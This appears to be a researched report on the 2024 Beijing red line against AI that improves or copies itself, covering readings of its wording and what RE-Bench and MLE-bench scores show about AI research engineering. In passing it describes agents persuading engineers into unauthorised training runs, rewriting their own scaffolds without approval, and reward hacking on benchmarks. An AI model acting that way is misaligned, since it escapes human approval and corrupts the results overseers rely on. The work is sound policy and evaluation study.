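# AI research-engineering results of 2024 and 2025 measured against the scientists' red line on AI that improves AI

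## The 2024 red line on AI that improves AI, and what would cross it

In AI policy, a red line is a limit that its supporters want governments and developers to treat as absolute. A group of computer scientists and governance experts proposed five such limits at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, including one on AI systems that copy or improve themselves. The part about improvement is directly relevant to AI companies, which now use their models for much of the work of building the next ones.

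People build today's AI systems, which takes time and means that staff know roughly what they built. The worry behind the red line is that a system that could do the building itself would remove both safeguards. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, separate two dangers. When AI does most of the research inside a company, staff see less of it, and accidents or sabotage become harder to catch. If that research also makes dangerous abilities grow quickly, governments and safety teams may fall behind. They call the routes to very fast improvement speculative and are highly uncertain whether any will work.

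### The Beijing statement

The meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 and was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together leading scientists from China and the West. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. FAR.AI's account of the event, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Governance scholars also attended, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto. On the second day the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to the organisers, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but the statement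 has no legal force.

In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories recalled that scientists and governments had coordinated during the Cold War to help avert nuclear war, and proposed red lines as a way for countries to coordinate again. Their non-exhaustive list has five headings: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks, and deception.

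Under the first of these headings, the signatories wanted no AI system to "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". A second sentence extends the ban from exact copies to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". An AI system that builds a separate system just as able as itself, called a successor system, therefore falls under the clause even if it doesn't change its own program.

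Unlike the other four clauses, the improvement clause has no word of degree. In those four, the signatories objected to systems that "unduly" increase their power, "substantially" help weapon designers, cause "serious" financial losses, or "consistently" mislead their designers. The phrase about similar or greater abilities sets a minimum for successor systems, but there is none for a system that improves itself, so on a literal reading a gain of one per cent would cross the line.

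Adding an adverb to the red line, as in "substantially improve itself", would not help much, because the wording would still have no numbers attached. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report from a technical workshop, discusses the same problem with "meaningful uplift", a phrase developers use for AI help with biological weapons. The phrase identifies the right concern, but nobody can enforce it consistently without numbers.

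### How people build a frontier model

The steps below outline this work to help judge whether an AI system could do it alone. They overlap and repeat in practice. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Its core is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. "Research engineering" here means the practical part of machine-learning research: writing code, running and debugging experiments, and tuning and measuring models.

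| Step | What people do | Research engineering? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Decide what to try next, such as a new model design or a cheaper route to the same quality | No: research judgement |
| Data | Collect, filter and mix text, code and other material; produce new examples | Mostly |
| Code | Write the programs that train the model and spread the work over many chips | Yes |
| Compute | Buy or rent chips and power, divide them among projects, keep the machines running | Only the last of these |
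| Training | Launch the run, watch for faults, adjust settings, restart after failures | Yes |
| Evaluation | Measure what the model can do and how safely it behaves; trace failures to their causes | Yes, apart from deciding what results would be good enough |
| Release | Decide whether to offer the model, to whom, and with which safeguards | No |

A full training run is too expensive to base on guesswork, so teams first test ideas on small models and then predict which results will hold at a larger size. Much of the day-to-day work consists of these small experiments. Clymer and colleagues call roughly the same work "software R&D", which covers machine-learning experiments, infrastructure and security engineering.

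So research engineering is the middle of the chain. A system could excel at it and still depend on people to choose the question, supply money and chips along the way, and decide whether to release the result. This limits what any test of research engineering can establish about the red line, because such a test can show that a system no longer needs people for certain steps but doesn't examine the others.

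Most tests of this kind examine agents. A language model takes in text and produces text, and an agent is a language model that takes actions in a loop to complete a task. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the result goes back into the model as text. This repeats until the model stops or the budget runs out. The program that runs this loop, called the scaffold, gives the model its tools, its prompts (the written instructions) and some form of memory. The same model can do well with one scaffold and badly with another, so a score always measures the model and scaffold together.

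An agent's score is also hard to interpret without human scores to compare it with. Suppose an agent spends eight hours on a training program and cuts its running time by a fifth. The agent is a weak engineer if skilled engineers with the same machine and the same eight hours usually cut it by half, but a remarkable one if they usually cut it by a twentieth. People's scores on the same or a comparable task are called the human baseline, and their value depends on who the people were and whether they worked under the same conditions as the agent. The Beijing clause doesn't compare AI systems with people, but baselines are still relevant to it because people now supply the assistance it refers to, and a system that matched them at every step could in principle do without them.

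### What has to be true for a system to cross the line

An AI crosses the red line only if the result is a better system, either the original or a successor. The signatories wrote of AI "systems", a broader term than "model" that most naturally includes the scaffold as well as the weights. On this reading, a system can improve without any change to its weights.

The words "be able to" make the improvement clause a limit on ability, so a system can cross the line without ever having used that ability. The signatories worded the power-seeking clause differently, writing that no system should "take actions" of a certain kind, and a system that had the ability but never used it would comply. FAR.AI's account supports reading the improvement clause as a limit on ability, since it describes a ban on developing systems that "can autonomously" do these things. Laboratory tests therefore count as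 evidence, because a model that builds a successor at a tester's request has still shown that it can.

The red line leaves open whether a model counts as "able" to train a successor if it has the skill but controls keep it away from the chips. The answer depends on whether one considers only the model's skill or also the controls around it. Whether the model has been released makes no difference, because the signatories wanted governments to apply the red lines to any system "developed or deployed".

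People always supply a system with something, such as electricity, so the assistance clause would be impossible to breach if it required literally no help. For the copying half of the line, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) sets a workable standard, requiring the system to carry out the entire process by itself and end with a separate, running copy. Improvement has no such clear end point. Clymer and colleagues offer a useful rule of thumb, defining "little human assistance" as no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. On that view, the help that counts is expert help, because if almost anyone with ordinary computer skills could replace the helpers, the expertise lies in the system.

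A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can measure quite well whether a system needs assistance, because that depends on what the system can do. Approval concerns what somebody has permitted and whether anything stops the system when nobody has. A benchmark can hardly measure the need for approval, since whoever starts the test has approved it. Evidence about approval has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of whether an agent stays within the permissions people gave it.

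### Approval and assistance: both, or either one?

The clause joins its two safeguards with "and", and the sentence allows two readings.

On the strict reading, a system crosses the line as soon as it can improve itself without one of the two safeguards, human permission or human help, even if it has the other. On the lenient reading, it crosses only when it can improve itself with neither.

Elementary logic favours the strict reading. To act without "A and B" is to act when "A and B" is false, and that conjunction is false whenever one part is missing:

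not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)

Similarly, if nobody may board without a ticket and a passport, a traveller with only a ticket may not board. The argument for the lenient reading is that the heading, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", and the organisers' summary both use the word "autonomous", and a system that waits for a person's permission is not autonomous in the usual sense.

The two readings give different results for a company whose model could build its own successor from start to finish, but which requires a person to authorise each run and enforces this with controls the model cannot get around. On the lenient reading, the company has not crossed the line. On the strict reading, its model already has, because it does not need assistance. The lenient reading therefore makes the clause a rule about control, which companies could satisfy at any level of capability with good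 enough controls, while the strict reading makes it a limit on capability.

The strict reading also covers the reverse case, where a system has help but no permission. For example, an agent might talk an engineer into starting a training run that the company never authorised. Experts at a London session in December 2025 raised a similar possibility, that capable models might persuade or instruct people to obtain resources for them, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. On the lenient reading, the unauthorised training run would fall outside the clause if the agent really needed the engineer's help. That seems a poor result for a rule about losing control of AI, which favours the strict reading.

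The strict version fits the wording better. But combined with a clause that sets no minimum size for an improvement, it makes the line very easy to cross.

### Four cases

Suppose an engineer asks a model to speed up the code that will train its next version. The model rewrites one slow routine, which cuts training time by a tenth. The engineer approved the work, and people still choose the data, pay for the chips, run the training and check the result. The model itself is no better than before, and its successor will be cheaper to make but not necessarily more able. Under the lenient reading, this is plainly permitted. It is also permitted under the strict reading if the whole successor is what counts as the improvement, since people supplied most of the steps. But if the faster code itself counts as an improvement of the "system", then the model made that improvement without assistance,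 and under the strict reading it crossed the line with a routine piece of programming. The sensible solution is to apply the threshold in the clause's second sentence and ask whether the system can produce, without help, another system of similar or greater ability.

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold is harder to judge. It might add a tool, change its standing instructions, or write a routine that checks its answers before it submits them. If its scores then go up, it has improved itself in the most literal sense, with no training run, very little compute, and perhaps no human help. A person presumably started the process but did not explicitly approve each edit, and an agent with permission to change its own files can keep changing them without further consent. Both safeguards can therefore be missing, and the case could cross the line on either reading. Most people don't call it a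 crossing because a better set of instructions seems like a small change. That may well be right, since a scaffold can only draw out what the weights already contain, but the statement does not distinguish small improvements from large ones. The London session discussed an outright ban on systems that update their own weights in real time, which would not cover this case at all.

A model that trains a much weaker model entirely by itself, from choosing the data to making the final measurements, does not cross the line on either reading, even if nobody approved the work. It has neither improved itself nor created a system of similar ability. Clymer and colleagues paraphrase the line as a ban on AI that improves "itself or other AI systems", and whether the case crosses that broader line is less clear. The case is still useful evidence that a system can do every step of training at a small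 scale. It leaves open whether the same skills would carry over to a frontier run, where faults are stranger and each mistake costs far more.

In the last case, a person approves every step without understanding any of it. An agent proposes an experiment, the person clicks "yes", and the agent reports a result and proposes another, until there is a successor system. On the strict reading, this crosses the line because a click is not assistance. On the lenient reading, it depends on whether the click counts as approval, which it formally does, and explicitly. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the Beijing clause in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* and argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, so an organisation honours the clause only if its people understand what they approve. Hadfield took part in the Beijing meeting, which gives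 this interpretation some weight, although she does not speak for the other signatories.

Bodkin and colleagues think AI may produce more work than experts can read long before it produces work they cannot follow. They propose an oral examination in which independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If those people could not, work on it would stop until they could. They would need a thorough grasp of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process behind it, but would not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because the field as a whole often cannot. That exemption is realistic, but it also shows how modest the standard for "understanding" has to be for anyone to pass. If the argument is sound, the two readings are closer than they first appear, because a person who understands each step well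 enough to refuse it is already giving a kind of assistance.

### Who has to prove it

The signatories put the burden on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems would not cross a red line, and named rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do so. They also asked for methods to make the lines measurable before there was a serious risk of crossing them, and for governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of compute or capability.

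Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the next dialogue in Venice, added that developers must make their demonstration to the authorities of their own country. It also proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for a model below such a threshold, but once a model passed it, the developer would have to provide a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The ability to train a weaker model without human help is a natural candidate for an early-warning threshold. Several developers have since added capability thresholds for AI research to their own voluntary safety policies.

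Because the Beijing rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, a low test score is only part of the case the developer has to make. A model that fails a research-engineering task has failed it with one scaffold, one budget and one set of instructions, and might have succeeded with a better scaffold. If critics had to prove danger instead, a string of such failures would more or less settle the matter. The Venice signatories said outright that testing gives too coarse a picture of a model to guarantee its safety.

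The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's AI policy site, considers whether developers of many current systems based on language models can meet such a standard and answers that "probably they cannot". Nobody can yet reliably trace why these models produce a given output, and people keep finding prompts that defeat their safeguards. The essay concludes that developers who cannot meet the standard must change their designs, as the operator of a nuclear plant would have to. A developer might reply that a standard no existing product can meet amounts to a moratorium. That reply has some force, but it concerns the strictness of the rule and does not supply the missing demonstration.

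### How later versions changed the wording

The requirement for human assistance was the first part of the Beijing clause to be dropped from later wordings. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, governments expressed concern about autonomous replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* quotes this passage beside the Beijing clause. The OECD essay likewise refers only to a system that copies or improves itself without human approval. Such wordings still require human control but no longer limit capability, so a system that builds its successor without human help complies if someone approved it beforehand.

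The best-known restatement also changes the red line's wording. Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, urging governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Its signatories include Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Xue and Hadfield, all of whom FAR.AI's account names as participants in the Beijing dialogue. The call names no specific red lines, but the campaign's website gives examples. One is a ban on systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", which the campaigners credit to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists. They added "significantly" and dropped "assistance", and both changes make the line harder to cross. The campaign stresses that it endorses none of its examples and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

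In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council list self-replication as an example of a red line, but not self-improvement. They give no reason, but their three tests for a good red line suggest one: the forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be obviously unacceptable, and the ban should apply everywhere. A running copy on another machine is easy to recognise, and few people would defend an unauthorised one. Improvements, however, can be of any size, and companies pay people to pursue them. The OECD essay argues that copying or improving without approval may be easier to define than power seeking, since it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. That is convincing for copying, but the scaffold case suggests that it doesn't hold for improvement.

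Clymer and colleagues came closest to a numerical threshold. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they described a threshold at which AI agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human assistance and less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. By "catastrophic" they mean enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. This threshold is far higher than the one in the Beijing clause, which a system could cross without becoming dangerous. They describe their thresholds as communication tools that should not trigger action by themselves.

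The dialogues have given the subject varying attention. The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, called for safety assurances from developers and verifiable red lines on AI behaviour, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China. The same week, Shanghai AI Lab presented a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that includes red lines and early-warning indicators for uncontrolled autonomous AI research. The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's published summary mentions loss of control over AI only as a future challenge.

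Researchers who work on AI are divided on whether such a line can function. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and many found "autonomous self-improvement" too abstract to measure. One participant said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the runaway growth that people fear. Another expected verification to be "a nightmare". Participants in the London session of December 2025 pointed out that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, and that because this help grows gradually, a line drawn at any point will look arbitrary. They also expected governments and companies to claim, on grounds of national security, that superficial human oversight is enough to satisfy a red line, which would make human approval without understanding official practice.

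## Timed research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench

RE-Bench, the Research Engineering Benchmark, gives an agent a machine-learning problem with a numerical goal and a time limit. Wijk and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Google DeepMind has since run it on several of its Gemini models to judge how close they are to automating AI research. The company took its human results from the original study, so they are second-hand here.

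### The tasks and the common scale

The benchmark has seven tasks, each of which takes a person several hours. Five of them give an idea of the range. In Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further). The Scaling Law Experiment concerns the formulas that predict a large model's performance from trials on small ones. In Restricted Architecture MLM, the agent has to build a masked language model, a type that learns by filling in hidden words, with limits on its design. In the last two of these, the agent fine-tunes GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to answer questions, and builds a scaffold for solving contest problems in the programming language Rust.

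The tasks measure results in different units, such as seconds for a script and correct answers for a question-answering model. To make the scores comparable, testers normalise each one against a reference solution that a person carefully prepared. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as the reference solution, but not necessarily as well as skilled people would in the same time. Google DeepMind plots the experts' results separately.

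### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro

In the tests described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), the testers left out the two tasks that need internet access, the GPT-2 task and the Rust task. They had done the same in August for security reasons, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The precaution is understandable, but it removed two of the tasks closest to the red line. In the GPT-2 task, an agent trains another model, though one far too weak to count as a successor system, and in the Rust task it builds a scaffold.

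The agent ran in a minimally modified scaffold from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. The testers gave it 32 hours for each task, split into 16 separate two-hour attempts. The benchmark's method also allows fewer, longer attempts.

To estimate what 16 attempts would achieve, the testers made 24 runs of each task. They then drew 16 of the 24 at random, recorded the best score, and repeated the draw many times. The spread of those best scores gives a 95 per cent confidence interval. This technique, called bootstrapping, shows how much a result depends on chance without requiring thousands of real runs.

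For the Scaling Law Experiment, the testers used the mean score instead of the best one, because the agent cannot see its score on that task and so cannot tell which of its attempts was best.

### Why the best of sixteen flatters an unreliable agent

Suppose that fifteen attempts score 0.2 and one scores 0.9. The mean is

(15 × 0.2 + 0.9) / 16 ≈ 0.24

but the best score is 0.9. An agent that scored 0.9 every time would get the same mark, although anybody who had to rely on a single attempt would much prefer it.

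Resampling softens the effect a little. Say that one run in the pool of 24 scores 0.9, the other 23 score 0.2, and the computer can draw the same run more than once. The chance that a sample of 16 includes the good run is then

1 − (23/24)^16 ≈ 0.49

About half the samples have a best score of 0.9 and the rest have 0.2, which gives an average of about 0.55 and a confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.9. A wide interval is therefore a warning that the agent may have been lucky. But the warning disappears even if the agent is only moderately reliable. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in 16, so its best score looks almost as dependable as that of an agent that never fails.

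The best score is still a reasonable measure when a computer can check the result. An engineer who wants a faster training script can run 16 agents overnight, time all the scripts and keep the fastest. Much of AI development can't be checked this way. When agents propose which data to collect or which research idea to pursue, an expert has to read all 16 answers and choose one, which is the kind of assistance the red line refers to. The mean is a better measure for such work, as it was for the scaling task.

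The 32-hour score comes from separate attempts of at most two hours each, so it is not evidence that an agent can work productively on one problem for 32 hours.

### The scores from 2025 and 2026

Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three of the five tasks. On the other two, Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, it scored roughly twice as high, but Google DeepMind still put its overall score "substantially below the alert threshold". Reaching the alert threshold is an early warning that a model may be approaching a capability threshold, the level at which the company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards.

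The averages do not show that the agent was much worse than a human engineer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives the figure for Gemini 3 Pro, along with a newer model's.

| Assessment | Model | Average score (reference solution = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 0.96 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.04 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode | 1.27 |

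Gemini 3 Pro slightly beat the reference solutions on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat them by about a quarter and was still below the alert threshold, so the threshold must be higher than 1.27, unless the company moved it between the two models. There is a case for setting it that high, because most of the scores are best attempts, which overstate the agent's usual performance, and experts with enough time may well beat the reference solutions too. In August Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which averaged 0.96, "still lags human performance overall". By November the average was still below the threshold but no longer worse than the human-written solutions.

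The three averages are not strictly comparable. Google DeepMind used Deep Think, a reasoning mode in which the model explores several hypotheses in parallel, for the August and February tests but apparently not for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the rise from 1.04 to 1.27 may come from extra computation, because the 32-hour budget limits time and not computing power. When Google DeepMind accounted for the cost of running the model in its cyberattack tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Deep Think mode performed considerably worse than the ordinary mode. It reported no such adjustment for RE-Bench, although its threshold for automated research requires costs comparable to a human team's.

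An average also does not show which tasks improved. Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled two of the five scores, but the average rose only from 0.96 to 1.04, a total gain of 0.4 across the five tasks. Either those two scores started low or some of the others fell.

The February result on Optimize LLM Foundry shows how much depends on the scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, against 94 for the reference solution. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human baseline, which is correct if one measures speed, because the agent's script takes half as long. Measured by the seconds saved, with the original script at 0 and the reference solution at 1, the score would be

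(300 − 47) / (300 − 94) ≈ 1.23

A logarithmic scale, which gives equal credit for every halving of the running time, would put it at about 1.6. The difference between 1.23 and 2 on one task changes a five-task average by 0.15, nearly twice the gap between Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, so small differences between these averages mean very little.

Whatever the scale, the model did better than the person who wrote the reference solution at the kind of work an engineer might hand over in the hope of training the next version faster. This is real progress in research engineering, but like the engineer's faster training code in the earlier example, it does not cross the red line.

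A high score may also partly reflect reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the task as intended. Other models had done this on RE-Bench, so Google DeepMind checked for it when testing Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Its staff read a sample of transcripts, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to speed up the sorting. They found no invalid experiments, and several strong results came from creative solutions. This is somewhat reassuring, but a spot check can miss cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is closely related to the model being tested.

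Contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data, is harder to rule out. RE-Bench is open-source and dates from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Later models have had more opportunity to learn from published discussions of the tasks. There is no evidence that contamination raised Gemini's scores, but the risk is a reason to trust new benchmarks more than old ones.

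### What a low score can rule out

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench mainly to rule out danger. AI researchers do much more than the benchmark covers, but Google DeepMind argues that "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low", a model is unlikely to meaningfully speed up AI progress. This argument assumes that a model able to speed up AI research would also do well on these tasks.

This is plausible for a model that works alone. An agent that cannot make a training script faster in 16 attempts is unlikely to be able to carry out a whole research programme. But the score also depends on METR's scaffold, so a developer who wants to rule out danger should try hard to raise the score before treating a low one as reassuring.

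The premise is much weaker for a model that works with people. Engineers might give a model hundreds of small jobs a day, each far shorter than a RE-Bench task, and correct its mistakes as they go. Their research could speed up considerably even if the model got stuck whenever they left it alone for two hours. Google DeepMind's framework treats acceleration and automation as separate capabilities, and the company accepts that either could appear without the other. Yet in November it inferred from Gemini 3 Pro's score on the automation test that the model could not substantially accelerate AI progress. It had been more careful in August, when it answered the same question about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with "Likely no".

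This weakness matters less for the red line than for Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold, because the red line concerns what a system can do without human help, and a low score on solo work is evidence about that.

The bigger difficulty is that the scores are no longer low. A model that beats the reference solutions by a quarter has done well by any ordinary standard, so the argument now depends on its score falling below a threshold the company chose. That threshold may be right, but the reasons for choosing it have to come from outside the benchmark.

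### Why a high score would not settle the matter

A very high score would not prove that a model can automate AI research. In the August card, Google DeepMind pointed out that the tasks limit how much background an agent has to absorb, which makes them simpler than typical machine-learning work. An engineer who joins a real project may spend weeks learning a large codebase and why earlier attempts failed. RE-Bench removes most of that work. The agent receives a problem that somebody else judged worth solving and a way to measure success.

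So a model could triple the reference score on every task without showing that it can choose a useful question or notice on the third day of a large training run that something has gone wrong. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2026) still answered "No", based on early evidence from a different test, InnovationEval.

Google DeepMind has relied less on RE-Bench for its later models. It reported no new score for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a faster model released in May 2026, and reasoned instead from Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) states that the model "excels at agents and coding" but has no meaningful new capabilities relevant to severe risks. Relying on the earlier model's results is reasonable for biology but less convincing for AI research, because coding and working as an agent are the skills RE-Bench measures.

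By October, Google DeepMind had added a broader assessment of its internal research. The assessment, reported in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found that people remain involved even where AI has taken over some components. It covers the parts of the job that RE-Bench omits. However, outsiders have to trust the company's judgement, whereas a sceptic with access to the model and enough chips can rerun the RE-Bench tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, sees a general move towards holistic assessments like this one and thinks they work only if a developer has a strong safety culture.

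## Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given set of data. It compares agents with the people who entered the competitions, whereas RE-Bench compares them with one prepared solution on each of its seven problems. OpenAI built MLE-bench and still uses it to track its models' progress towards self-improvement.

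### Competitions, test sets and medals

MLE-bench draws on the 5,673 completed competitions Kaggle had on record. It leaves out those organised by Kaggle's community and keeps 75 of the other 586, which were screened by hand for tasks that call for modern machine-learning skills. It sorts the 75 by how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time spent training models.

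| Complexity | Engineer's time | Competitions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 2 hours | 22 | Name a dog's breed from a photograph |
| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 | Recommend clothes to H&M's customers |
| High | Over 10 hours | 15 | Find ink in scans of ancient scrolls |

Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test questions secret even after a competition ends. When it did, the researchers built a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting a tenth of it aside. They checked that Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on the old and new sets. The method works well for large collections of photographs but less well for small ones. Entrants in the scroll competition had three training samples, and the researchers moved one of them into the new test set. An agent therefore learns from two samples and is scored on one, which makes it hard to rank reliably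 against the original entrants. Chan and colleagues expect the scores to be comparable "especially on average", and the average is safer to use than the score from a single competition.

An agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the competition's final leaderboard. The top 40 per cent of teams earn at least a bronze in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999, and the top 10 per cent in those with 1,000 or more. In a competition with 2,000 teams, 200 earn a medal, but only 14 of those are gold. The headline score is the percentage of attempts that win a medal of any colour. A score of 100 per cent would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

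The agent has 24 hours for each competition and a machine with one GPU, the type of chip that does most of the computation in training models. The GPU is an Nvidia A10 with 24 gigabytes of memory. The agent can check the format of its predictions file as often as it likes, but the checker gives no score. Human entrants often had weeks or months, and many competitions let them submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. But the agent has the advantage of methods and software that didn't exist when many of the competitions took place.

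Under the rules, an agent may not use its own knowledge to write predictions into the submission file. It must produce them with a separate model, so a valid attempt is a small but complete model-building project.

### The results of October 2024

The best agent in the original study won a medal in about one of every six attempts. It combined o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with AIDE, a scaffold that the company Weco AI designed for Kaggle competitions.

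| Model | Scaffold | Won a medal | Beat the median entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE | 16.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | AIDE | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIDE | 7.6% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 4.4% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | AIDE | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | MLAB | 0.8% | 1.9% |

The median entrant is not a demanding standard, because anyone can enter a Kaggle competition and many do so casually. Yet o1-preview failed to beat the median in 70 per cent of its attempts, and in 17 per cent it did not produce a valid file.

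With GPT-4o, the choice of scaffold changed the score by a factor of about eleven, while switching models inside AIDE changed it by a factor of less than six. AIDE writes a solution, runs it, and searches through variations, prompting the model to improve its score until time runs out or it reaches a cap on the number of solutions. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose scaffolds that let the model decide when it has finished, and it often stopped far too early. GPT-4o scored so low with MLAB that a test using only that scaffold would have suggested the model could hardly do this work.

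More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold. It averaged seven golds over the 75 competitions, and Kaggle requires five for its highest title, Grandmaster. Chan and colleagues caution against the comparison because the test sets were altered and the agents had newer tools. The high proportion of golds is another reason for caution. An agent slightly better than most entrants would win mainly bronzes. Winning several golds while failing in most competitions looks more like a modern method easily beating older ones in a few competitions. The dates fit this explanation, since the models won their medals in competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 and struggled with later ones, which are often harder as well.

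Results also depend heavily on the choice of competitions. In April 2024, Weco AI claimed that AIDE beat more than half of human competitors on Kaggle tasks the company had selected itself. On MLE-bench, the best models then available beat the median entrant only about 10 per cent of the time.

### More attempts, more time and more hardware

The researchers ran o1-preview 16 times on each competition, which let them estimate what it would achieve with several attempts. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a competition in which c of n runs won a medal,

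pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. The benchmark's figure is the average over all 75 competitions.

Suppose an agent wins a medal in 2 of its 16 runs. For a single attempt,

pass@1 = 1 − 14/16 = 12.5%

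For eight attempts, there are 12,870 ways to choose eight runs from 16, and 3,003 of them miss both successes:

pass@8 = 1 − 3,003/12,870 ≈ 77%

A cruder method would treat 12.5 per cent as the exact chance of success and calculate 1 − 0.875^8, which gives only 66 per cent. Researchers prefer the formula with combinations because the cruder method gives estimates that are too low on average when there are few runs.

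With eight attempts, o1-preview's score doubled from 16.9 to 34.1 per cent. If the agent had a 16.9 per cent chance of a medal in every competition, it would win at least one in eight attempts about 77 per cent of the time. The real figure is less than half of that, so its successes must be concentrated in certain competitions. It won medals fairly regularly in some, but in about two-thirds of the competitions it won none in eight attempts.

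Repeated attempts can partly make up for a weaker model. GPT-4o scored 17.0 per cent with six attempts, almost exactly what o1-preview scored with one. Like the best-of-sixteen scores on RE-Bench, GPT-4o's score is valid only if somebody can pick out the best attempt, which the benchmark's grader does by consulting the answers.

Extra time helped GPT-4o less than extra attempts. Its score rose from 8.7 to 11.8 per cent when it had 100 hours per competition instead of 24 and AIDE's cap was raised tenfold. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added the rest slowly. Six separate attempts roughly doubled the score while taking at most 144 hours in total. Part of the difference is that the grader picks out the best of the six attempts, whereas AIDE has to choose its own best solution in a single long run. It sometimes chose badly enough that the number of medals fell over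 time.

A second GPU brought no clear gain. GPT-4o scored 10.2 per cent with two GPUs, 8.7 with one and 9.1 with none, and the standard error on the first figure was two points. The researchers read several of the logs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. Since GPT-4o won about as many medals without any GPU, its successes cannot have depended on training large models well.

### Could the models have known the answers?

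Kaggle's competitions are public, and successful entrants often publish their code, so a model's training data may include a winning solution. Chan and colleagues looked for this contamination in several ways.

The researchers first used a plagiarism detector to compare every medal-winning submission with the leading public solutions to the same competition. None passed the 60 per cent similarity that would have triggered a human review. They then used a second tool to search the agents' logs for broken rules, such as predictions typed in by hand. It flagged 14 per cent of o1-preview's winning submissions, but the researchers checked these and judged them all false alarms.

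Even without copying code, a model could benefit from contamination by remembering that a certain approach won and writing fresh code for it. To test for this, the researchers measured how strongly GPT-4o's base model (the model before its final stages of training) predicted the words of each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. A model tends to find text more predictable if it saw that text in training. They found no correlation between the text's predictability and GPT-4o's scores. They then rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide where the problems came from, and GPT-4o scored 8.4 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent on the originals.

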